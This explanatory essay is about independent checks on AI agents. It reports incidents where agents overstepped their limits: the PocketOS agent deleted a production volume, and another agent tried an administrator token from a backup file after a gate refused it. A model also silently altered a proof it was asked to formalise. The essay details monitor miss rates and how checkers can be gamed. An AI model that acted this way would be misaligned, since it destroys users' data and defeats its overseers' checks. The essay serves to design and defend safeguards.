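| Evidence | Both read the same outdated inventory | The checker reads the live system or another record |
| Rule | Both assume that an account without logins is unwanted | Someone writes the checker's rule from the purpose of the action |
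| Code | Both call the same faulty selection routine | The checker has its own routine, preferably a simpler one |
| Model | Both misread the request in the same way | A different model or a fixed program does the checking |
| Context | The checker reads the agent's explanation and adopts its mistake | The checker gets the request and the facts, without the explanation |
| Authority | The agent can edit the check, skip it or find another route | Only the checker holds the credential that can delete |

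An independent check usually benefits most from separate evidence. At PocketOS, a ten-line program that looked up the volume would have found grounds to block the action, while a second model, even an unrelated one, would have found none if it read only the agent's claim about staging.

Whether the checker should ignore the proposer's explanation is not obvious. The explanation may contain a useful fact, such as a colleague's approval that morning, but it also presents the mistaken belief in its most persuasive form. The checker can treat the supposed approval as a claim and verify it with the colleague or in the approval record.

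The other five separations are worth little without separate authority, because the proposer can bypass the check. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a file of written rules with an enforced gate for four coding agents. In one run, an agent tried to clear a lock through an address that purges a calendar, and the gate refused seven times. The agent then reported that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The PocketOS agent did something similar with more success. The experiment's formal outcome was "no verdict" because such attempts were rare. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and agents without a gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

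The proposer must not control the check's settings either. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company limits its own coding agent to certain kinds of *sandbox*, an area where programs have restricted access. The permitted kinds are listed in a requirements file, separate from the ordinary configuration.

### A gate for the same request

Suppose that PocketOS had sent every deletion through a gate, a small service that holds the only token able to delete volumes. The agent can submit a request but can't read the token. The gate then gathers the facts for itself:

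```
function review(request):
    volume  = ask the provider what request.volume_id refers to
    env     = look up volume.id in the company's inventory
    written = ask the provider when volume.id last changed
    scope   = ask the provider everything the deletion removes
    backup  = restore the newest copy from separate storage

    refuse if any answer is missing
    refuse if volume is not the kind of object requested
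    refuse if env is not "staging"
    refuse if written is less than 7 days ago
    refuse if scope is more than one volume or 50 GB
    refuse if backup does not open or is older than written

    delete volume.id, once, within 5 minutes
```

The inventory lists every volume and its environment. The program that creates the volumes maintains the inventory, which agents can read but not edit. For the restore test, the gate loads the backup into an empty database and counts the records, because a backup file can exist and still be unusable. The backup must also be newer than the last write to the volume, or it will lack the latest data.

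| Step | Mistake it catches | Mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve the identifier at the provider | An identifier for the wrong kind of object, as at Atlassian | The wrong object of the right kind |
| Read the environment from the inventory | A production volume that the agent takes for staging | A volume that the inventory lists wrongly |
| Look for recent writes | A database in active use, whatever its label | Data that people only read, or update once a year |
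| Compare the scope with a fixed limit | A request that removes far more than the task needs | One small volume that happens to be vital |
| Test a restore from separate storage | Backups that are damaged, out of date or on the same volume | Errors that the backup copied along with the data |
| Bind the approval to one object | A different or second deletion under the same approval | A mistaken approval of that very object |
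| Refuse if an answer is missing | A failed lookup that would otherwise count as "no problem found" | A lookup that returns a wrong answer |

By Crane's account, three of these steps could each have stopped the PocketOS request, because the volume was in production, rental companies were presumably adding bookings to it all day, and the newest backup he could find was three months old. The agent asked to delete a single volume, so the limit on scope would have helped only if it counted the backups. An agent could also delete fifty small volumes one at a time, so the limit should apply to a day's total as well as to each request.

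The gate deletes the volume itself. If it answered "yes" and handed over the token, the agent could use the token on anything.

Some shared assumptions remain. The gate gets the object's identity, last write and scope from the provider, so one fault in the provider's records could make all three wrong. The inventory and the restore test don't rely on those records. No step checks whether anyone wants the volume deleted, so an idle staging volume with a good backup would pass even if deleting it did nothing to repair the login. The gate would also block many reasonable requests, such as deleting a staging database that someone used yesterday, and a person would have to decide those.

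### Simple monitors in control systems

Control engineers were building checks of this kind long before AI agents existed. In a 2001 paper, the computer scientist Lui Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust, and described how a simple program can keep a complex one safe. His design, the *Simplex architecture*, combines two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

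Normally, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and, if it nears danger, switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this to machines whose complex controller relies on deep learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought, which is to concentrate verification on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller because engineers can't verify the complex one to current standards.

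The monitor must intervene before the machine reaches a dangerous state, because the simple controller needs time to act. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Suppose a tank must never fill above 100 cm, the water rises by at most 2 cm a second, and the emergency valve takes five seconds to close. The water can rise 10 cm while the valve closes, so the tank is recoverable only up to 90 cm. If the monitor checks once a second, the water can rise another 2 cm between checks, so the monitor has to start closing the valve whenever it finds the level above 88 cm.

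Simplex has its own common-cause weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the monitor or the simple controller, the protection is lost. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves both to a separate chip.

In the related *doer/checker* pattern, the doer issues commands and the checker blocks any that fall outside a safe envelope, often by shutting off the doer's output. If the doer can override the checker for manoeuvres it has classified as safe, such as driving a car through a narrow gap, a malfunctioning doer can misclassify a dangerous manoeuvre and override the checker for that too. The alternative is a checker that can recognise more situations as safe, which makes it more complex and gives engineers more to verify.

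A gate for deletions has a simple fallback, which is to leave the data alone. The safe envelope is harder to define than the tank's, because a sensor can measure the water level but nothing measures whether anyone will need a database. A "staging" label or "no writes for seven days" is only indirect evidence that nobody will. A deletion without a backup also has no margin like the last 12 cm of the tank. A single command makes the data unrecoverable, so the gate has to decide before the command runs.

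### Models that review an agent's commands

A fixed program can guard a few known operations, but a coding agent may run thousands of different commands, so developers use language models to review them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer for Claude Code. Operations that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without review. Most other actions go to a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the prose because the agent could use it to talk the classifier into approving something, and the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, including both the prose and the results made the classifier worse at catching actions that go beyond what the user authorised.

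The classifier first gives a quick verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons about the actions it flagged. This second stage reduces false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but raises the share of overeager actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic also says auto mode should block an agent from searching the user's files for other tokens after a login error, a situation that closely resembles the PocketOS case.

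OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks permission to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that answers these requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this reviewer also receives the main agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts itself, but rarely does.

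| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| What it receives | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and command results |
| What goes ahead unreviewed | Reading, and edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox already permits |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
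| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real commands | At most 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |

The miss rates aren't comparable, because the test cases came from different sources. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 99.3% of simulated attacks that used planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also covered destructive deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

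Both reviewers run separately from the agent and have a narrower job, but each comes from the same company as the agent and may be the same model. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which the agent also ran on Sonnet 4.6. The agent received maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job, some with vaguer instructions than others. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts those types of action. Another Claude model labelled the actions as safe or dangerous, with some human verification, so the 81% depends partly on that model's judgement. Still, the result suggests that a miss rate measured on one set of cases may not apply to vaguer requests.

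### One action at a time

An agent often plans several actions before running any of them, and reviewing the whole batch at once takes less work. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, August 2026) tested how this affects the reviewer's accuracy. The researchers took correct plans for online-shop service and for tasks across several apps, then replaced one action with a wrong one that the software would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. Six language models judged the correct and wrong versions, seeing either the action alone or the action with up to seven of the planned actions before it.

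A reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything, so Han and colleagues subtracted the share of correct plans rejected from the share of wrong plans rejected. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that rejects both equally often scores 0. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open model, on the shop tasks:

| Actions per review | Wrong plans rejected | Correct plans rejected | Score |
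|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 |

All six models did best on batches of one or two actions, on both kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.95 on single shop actions but 0 on batches of eight, because it rejected every batch.

The main reason seems to be missing information. If a plan looks up an order and then changes it, a reviewer who judges both steps in advance can't know what the lookup will return. When Han and colleagues supplied the results of the earlier steps, Llama rejected only 29% of the correct eight-action plans, and its score rose to 0.49. The shop tasks provided only 31 correct plans, so small differences between batch sizes are uncertain. Each wrong plan contained just one wrong action, so the experiment can't show whether reviewing actions one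 at a time would miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look harmless.

These results can be reconciled with Anthropic's, whose classifier did better without the output of earlier commands, because the reviewers had different jobs. Han and colleagues asked their reviewers to confirm details such as order numbers, which requires a record to compare them with. Anthropic's classifier mainly judges whether the user authorised an action, and Anthropic accepts that the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

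A checker can get the facts directly from the system instead of relying on the agent's account of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives the current state of the git repository before judging a command that could discard uncommitted work.

### What a human approver needs to see

Crane wants cloud providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. This requires a person's approval but doesn't give that person independent evidence about the volume. Someone who mistakenly believes the volume belongs to staging will type its name correctly and still lose the data.

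The approver needs the facts that the gate gathered, in a form that makes a mistake visible. For PocketOS, the request might have looked like this (the volume's name and the time of the last write are invented):

```
DELETE VOLUME "bookings-main"
Environment:        PRODUCTION      (company inventory)
Last write:         40 seconds ago  (provider)
Also deletes:       all backups on this volume
Newest other copy:  3 months old    (restore test)
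Agent's task:       routine work in staging
Can be undone:      no
```

If the gate couldn't determine something, the line should read "unknown" rather than be left out. The agent's reasons can wait until the approver has formed a view, just as a second nurse should work out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer. The approval should cover only this volume and be valid only once. Similarly, when Codex users override a refusal, they approve one exact action for one retry, which the reviewer then checks again.

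Even a clear request won't help if the approver has stopped reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may read a plan more carefully because they can tell whether it is what they wanted, whereas a single command may mean little to them. Plans are also more open to differences of taste, so attention probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

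Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Early in a session, about 17% of testers caught the command, but after 50 or more prompts only about 5% did. The testers had none of their own data at stake, so developers working on their own systems might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. The decline over a session is still a strong reason to ask people for permission only rarely.

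Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

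### Cost, false alarms and habit

The full gate would be too slow for every command, because restoring a large database can take hours and the person who should approve a deletion may be asleep. But few commands need it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and only some of the remaining 720 could have destroyed anything.

False alarms are a more serious objection because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's published rates, the classifier would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six alarms would be false. Someone who had to investigate every alarm would soon expect the next one to be false.

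Developers can reduce this burden by sending the refusal back to the agent first. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals, without involving the user. But the agent may look for a way around the check instead of a safer method, so both companies' systems interrupt it after three refusals in a row.

OpenAI deliberately accepted slightly more missed errors from its automatic code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a slow or noisy tool. That tradeoff is reasonable for code that someone can still correct after the review, but less so for an irreversible deletion, where one missed error can do far more harm than dozens of interruptions.

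People bypass checks that interrupt them too often. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A strict check on ordinary commands can therefore protect a system less than a lenient one, because users will switch the strict one off or write an exception that also covers dangerous commands.

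### Delayed deletion and tested backups

All these checks depend on someone or something judging correctly whether a deletion is safe, but a delay limits the damage even when that judgment is wrong. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway held volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours but carried out deletions requested through its API immediately. It now applies the delay to both. If that rule had been in place in April, Crane, who was contacting Railway within ten minutes, could have reversed the deletion even after the agent made the same wrong guess.

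The delay works best if the volume goes offline immediately. If the database kept running for another 48 hours, nobody would notice the mistake until the data were gone. When the database stops, its users complain, and their complaints don't depend on the agent's guess or on the company's inventory. They won't complain in time about an archive they open once a year, so rarely used data need a longer delay. The agent's credential must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the bin.

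A delay before deletion protects data only from the deletion methods it covers. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data by running a command inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that the cases were very different, because the safeguard that saved PocketOS applied to deleting a whole volume.

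Backups can cover both cases if they are out of the proposer's reach. Google Cloud once deleted the data of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, even though the data were replicated across regions. Replication guards against the loss of a data centre, but a deletion by the provider can remove every copy. UniSuper had kept backups elsewhere, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* notes, but its members still couldn't see their balances for a few weeks.

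PocketOS had a usable backup too, but for more than 30 hours nobody at Railway could tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A company that regularly restores its backups to a spare database knows in advance how long recovery takes and how much recent data it would lose. The restore test also needs some independence from the backup program. If the program uses the same list of tables to make the copy and to check it, it will approve a backup that is missing an unlisted table. An employee who searches the restored copy for yesterday's bookings would probably notice the missing data.

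Neither measure can undo effects outside the system. If an agent publishes customer records or emails them to a stranger, restoring the database won't make them private again, so a gate has to stop that action before it happens.

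## When can a small, simple checker vouch for a large, unreliable system?

An agent's claim that nobody uses a database comes with no evidence a program could test, so a gate has to look up the facts itself. For some answers, though, the proposer can also supply a *certificate*, evidence that a short program can check to establish that the answer is correct. A wrong answer has no valid certificate, so it doesn't matter how the proposer found the answer or how often it makes mistakes.

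### Five servers in two data centres

In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn proposes that programs should justify their answers in a way their users can easily check. His first example is testing whether the points in a graph (a set of points with lines between some of them) can be coloured black or white so that each line joins a black point to a white one. A conventional program answers only yes or no, while a certifying program also returns the colouring if the answer is yes, or an odd cycle (a closed route along an odd number of lines) if the answer is no.

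Suppose a company wants to split five servers between two data centres so that no server shares a building with its backup partner. The pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. A program reports that this is possible, with A, C and E in the first centre and B and D in the second. The checker confirms that each of the four pairs is split.

Then someone adds the pair E–A. The program now outputs "no" and the route A–B–C–D–E–A. Servers along this route must alternate between the centres. If A is in the first, B must be in the second, C in the first, D in the second and E in the first, which puts E in the same centre as A. The same clash occurs on any closed route with an odd number of steps. The checker only has to confirm that every step is on the company's list, the route ends where it began, and the number of steps is odd.

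Neither check repeats the search, so neither inherits its bugs. A faulty program might put A and B in the same centre, or add a nonexistent pair to complete a cycle, and the checker would reject either result. Mehlhorn and Schweitzer say in *Progress on Certifying Algorithms* that the user can be sure of the output without trusting the program.

A small checker lets a user accept a large system's answer without taking it on trust only if the checker is correct and the user understands why the certificate proves the answer. Otherwise, the user is trusting the checker's author. It may be feasible to formally prove that the checker works even if the program it checks is far too complicated for such a proof. The program and the checker also read the same list of server-backup pairs. If the list leaves out a pair, the checker may approve a plan that puts that server and its backup in the same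 building.

### Certificates for safety and for impossibility

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University applied this idea in *proof-carrying code*, a method that lets an operating system run an outsider's program at full speed without trusting its author. The system publishes safety rules, for example that a program may use only its own area of memory, and the author attaches a proof that the program obeys them. The system then works out from the code what must be true for the program to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that.

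The recipient must derive this list of conditions from the received code, because the author might attach a valid proof about a different program. This also protects against tampering. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program still obeys the rules. But the guarantee covers only those rules, so a network filter that throws away every message could pass because it never touches memory it shouldn't.

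A *SAT solver* looks for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions. If it finds one, the solution is the certificate. If it reports that none exists, it can supply a proof in which each line follows from earlier lines by a simple rule. Take the conditions "a or b", "not a, or b", and "not b". The first two imply b whether or not a is true, and b contradicts the third. The checker only has to confirm those two steps, even if the solver used thousands of lines of code to find them.

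These proofs can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. They found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824, which a short program can check almost at once. No such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and the proof of that took up about 200 terabytes. It is too long for anyone to read, but people only need to understand the rule that each line must follow. Someone must also check that the conditions given to the solver describe the colouring problem.

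### What Lean's kernel settles

Proof assistants extend the method to mathematics in general. In Lean, a person or an AI model writes a statement and its proof as code. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each one against fixed logical rules. The software that helps people and models find proofs is much larger, but its mistakes shouldn't matter, since the kernel rechecks the result.

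An AI model can therefore be a useful mathematician even if most of its attempts fail. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the help of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day later the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

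OpenAI's October 6 release shows the difference a certificate makes. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI says some of the results without one could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

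The model tried roughly 4,000 problems. Even a large number of failures does no harm when the kernel determines which attempts count as solved, but if a reader or another model judges them by their text, the most convincing errors will be accepted too.

### The statement, the proof and the paper

The kernel can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that no withdrawal can leave a bank account overdrawn. She represents balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines subtraction for these numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "the balance minus the withdrawal is at least 0" is therefore true of every withdrawal, including those the bank should refuse. The kernel correctly accepts a proof of this statement, but the proof doesn't show that the account can't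 be overdrawn.

Many mathematicians will read the formal statement of a famous problem and argue about its definitions, but a formal statement about one company's software may be read only by the person who wrote it.

Mathematical results usually also come with a paper in ordinary language, which the kernel never checks. OpenAI announced on September 8 that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two don't match.

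They begin with a simple case. The polynomial $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, because $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factors $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, while $p(0) = 1$. They asked the model to write that argument in Lean. It used the correct factors instead, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the resulting proof. Lean's acceptance therefore did not confirm the original argument.

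In OpenAI's proof, one lemma limits the size of a function and its first $m$ derivatives. According to the paper, this requires control over $m + 4$ derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem requires $m + 5$, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. A later bound on the effects of pressure also has a different statement and proof in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper's proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in her own work is relying on a claim that this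 Lean theorem doesn't establish.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they rank as harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a universal translator, but a mathematician can still compare one page of prose with one page of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra for part of their comparison and told it in advance that they were concerned about the lemma. Such a leading prompt would normally make the reply poor evidence, but this reply cited particular lines of the paper and the code, so a reader can check it without trusting the model.

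People may also learn very little from a checked proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have struggled to gain any understanding from it.

### When the kernel is wrong

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. The developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how it passed both checkers.

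Lean's kernel simplifies some complicated definitions before checking them. In doing so, it dropped certain parts unchecked, so a proof could hide nonsense there. Nanoda did check those parts, but because of an unrelated fault it failed to verify a name in one kind of expression. The false proof used that kind of expression in the place the kernel skipped. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within hours of the report on July 28. Nanoda had been fixed a week earlier, so the false proof got past both checkers only with an older version of nanoda.

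A proof can be built to exploit a different bug in each version of a kernel. The Hindustan Times article on the Riemann proof says that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, which was true here but didn't help. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that unrelated faults in voting programs could produce the same wrong output. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because that part of its code was ported from the original.

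More faults turned up that summer. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's notes of August 10 list several others. Many required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel. Two, including the one behind the Collatz case, also affected people who used comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from a possibly dishonest source. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that other proof assistants have had such bugs too.

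The software around the kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked with blue ticks as a proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function for cutting up strings, outside the kernel.

Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, a test case for Lean checkers, targets an even simpler mistake. When a proof file defines a new type of object, it also lists the rules for reasoning about that type. A checker should work out the rules itself and compare them with the list, but a careless one may compare the list with itself. It will then always find a match and will accept a proof of a contradiction.

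None of this makes the kernel a poor checker. The Collatz bug could be triggered only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, which ordinary proofs don't do, and anyone can recheck an old proof with a repaired version. The developers can also add a test for each fault they discover. But a proposer that searches for anything the checker will accept is harder to guard against than one that makes accidental errors.

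### A failure rate times a chance of imperfection

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to show how much confidence a simple checker adds if it is probably, but not certainly, free of faults. Either of the station's two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly claim that it had no design faults.

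Let $p$ be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a random demand. Let $q$ be the probability that the simple one, B, is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reactor is in danger only if both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p \times q.$$

To be safe, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If $p$ is one in a thousand and $q$ is one in a hundred, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

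Eckhardt and Lee showed that multiplying two systems' failure rates doesn't give the chance that both fail, because both tend to fail on the same hard demands. But whether the checker has a fault doesn't depend on the demand, and one failure of the large system doesn't change whether it has one.

Suppose a hundred power stations each have a simple system, B, built by the same careful process, and ninety-nine of these systems are perfect. Those ninety-nine stations are safe whatever A does. At the remaining station, B might fail whenever A does, which is once in a thousand demands. The average failure rate across all hundred stations would then be one in 100,000. But the true rate at any particular station is either zero or up to one in a thousand, and the operators don't know which.

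### Where the product can mislead

"Perfect" here means free of critical failures. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the word "correct" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, which are often wrong. A valid proof that B meets its specification is strong evidence of perfection, but B can still be imperfect if the specification is flawed, as with the bank's theorem about withdrawals.

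When someone relies on a Lean proof, $q$ must therefore cover the statement and the surrounding software as well as the kernel. Suppose the kernel has a one in a thousand chance of a fault, and there is a one in twenty chance that the statement doesn't express what the programmer meant. Then $q$ is about 5%, and a perfect kernel would barely lower it. Having a second person read the statement would help the programmer more.

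Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ exactly, and doubts about one may be correlated with doubts about the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues treat this as a remaining difficulty with the method in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. If A fails in testing, for instance, an assessor may wonder whether anyone understood the requirements, and a misunderstanding would affect B as well.

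Suppose she is 90% sure that the requirements are sound. If they are, $p$ is 0.0001 and $q$ is 0.001. If they aren't, $p$ is 0.01 and $q$ is 0.1. Her weighted averages are 0.00109 for $p$ and 0.0109 for $q$, and multiplying them gives about one failure in 84,000 demands. But she should multiply $p$ by $q$ within each case and then take the weighted average of the results, which gives about one in 10,000. Multiplying the averages makes the system look more than eight times safer than she has reason to believe.

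Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability $C$ for faults that affect both systems. In that case they assume that both are certain to fail, which gives a bound of roughly

$$C + p \times q,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are now the assessor's averages. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for $C$, in line with the limits that British assessors place on such claims. With $p$ at one in a thousand, the bound changes as follows:

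| Chance that the simple system is imperfect | Joint failures without shared faults, at most | Joint failures with $C$ included, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 99,000 |

Below the second row, extra work on the simple system gains little, because most of the remaining risk comes from faults the two systems share. The engineers would do better to look for those faults, such as a misunderstood requirement or a sensor that feeds both systems.

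The product also depends on the assumption that A is no more likely to fail when B is imperfect. This is reasonable for a reactor, whose main protection system doesn't search for flaws in its backup, but doubtful for an AI proposer. An AI model that keeps trying until the checker accepts something may in effect be searching for the checker's flaws, even if nobody intended it. That search can end only in a right answer or in failure if the checker is perfect, but a flawed checker can accept a false proof that exploits its flaw.

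If such a search always finds the flaw, the chance of accepting a wrong answer rises from $p \times q$ to $q$, or from one in 100,000 to one in a hundred in the first example. Engineers can keep that chance lower by holding back a second checker that the proposer can't test its attempts against. They should also ask how many attempts failed before one passed.

### A compiler that hid its own changes

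Programmers use another kind of check when they read a program's source code to make sure it is safe. But the computer runs an executable, which a program called a compiler produces from the source code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how a compiler can make this review worthless.

Many compilers compile their own source code. The attacker first changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would find this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new executable. After compiling this version once, the attacker deletes both changes from the source.

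The source is now clean, but the executable still contains both changes and puts them into the new compiler when someone uses it to compile that source. Neither rereading the source nor recompiling it with the corrupted compiler will reveal them. Both checks assume that the executable faithfully translates what people read.

David A. Wheeler's answer, *diverse double-compiling*, brings in a second compiler:

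```
A = the compiler under suspicion (an executable)
s = the source code that A is supposed to come from
T = a second compiler

1. compile s with A    and check that the result is A
2. compile s with T    and call the result X1
3. compile s with X1   and call the result X2
4. compare X2 with A, bit by bit
```

X1 will normally differ from A, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same instructions. But if both translated `s` faithfully, X1 and A should behave the same way and therefore produce identical output when they compile `s`. X1 produces X2, and the first step confirmed that A produces A, so X2 should be identical to A.

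If A contains Thompson's hidden code and T doesn't, then X1 and X2 are both clean, so X2 won't match A.

T must not contain the same hidden code, or any other code that would corrupt `s` in the same way. Buying T from another company doesn't guarantee this, because T may have inherited the attack if it was built with A or a descendant of A. Shared libraries or an operating system could also tamper with both compilers' output. T can be old and slow, and it doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it can compile `s`.

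T can have bugs, just as the second instrument used to test Hubble's mirror could be less precise than the first. A bug that affects `s` will usually make X2 differ from A, so it causes a false alarm rather than a false match. In Wheeler's first trial, on a small compiler called tcc, the first mismatches came from ordinary defects. A harmless time stamp in the executable can also cause a mismatch.

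Some evidence suggests that different compilers rarely share accidental bugs. The computer scientist Regehr and his group, who reported 300 compiler bugs over about three years, ran random programs through several compilers and compared the results. They never saw two independent compilers give the same wrong answer. He suggests that this is because most of these bugs are deep in the optimiser, where each compiler works on its own internal representation. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, more of the difficulty came from the specification, which all the programmers shared.

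He concedes to a reader that his method can't detect an error that every compiler makes. He adds that many C++ compilers use the same front end, the part that reads the source. Someone choosing T should therefore check which components it uses and what built it.

A match shows that A corresponds to `s`, provided that T and the tools around it didn't carry the same corruption. It doesn't show that `s` is harmless. If an attacker leaves the password openly in the source, the compiler will still pass, but a reviewer then has a chance of finding the password, which nobody had before.

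### Is the deletion wanted?

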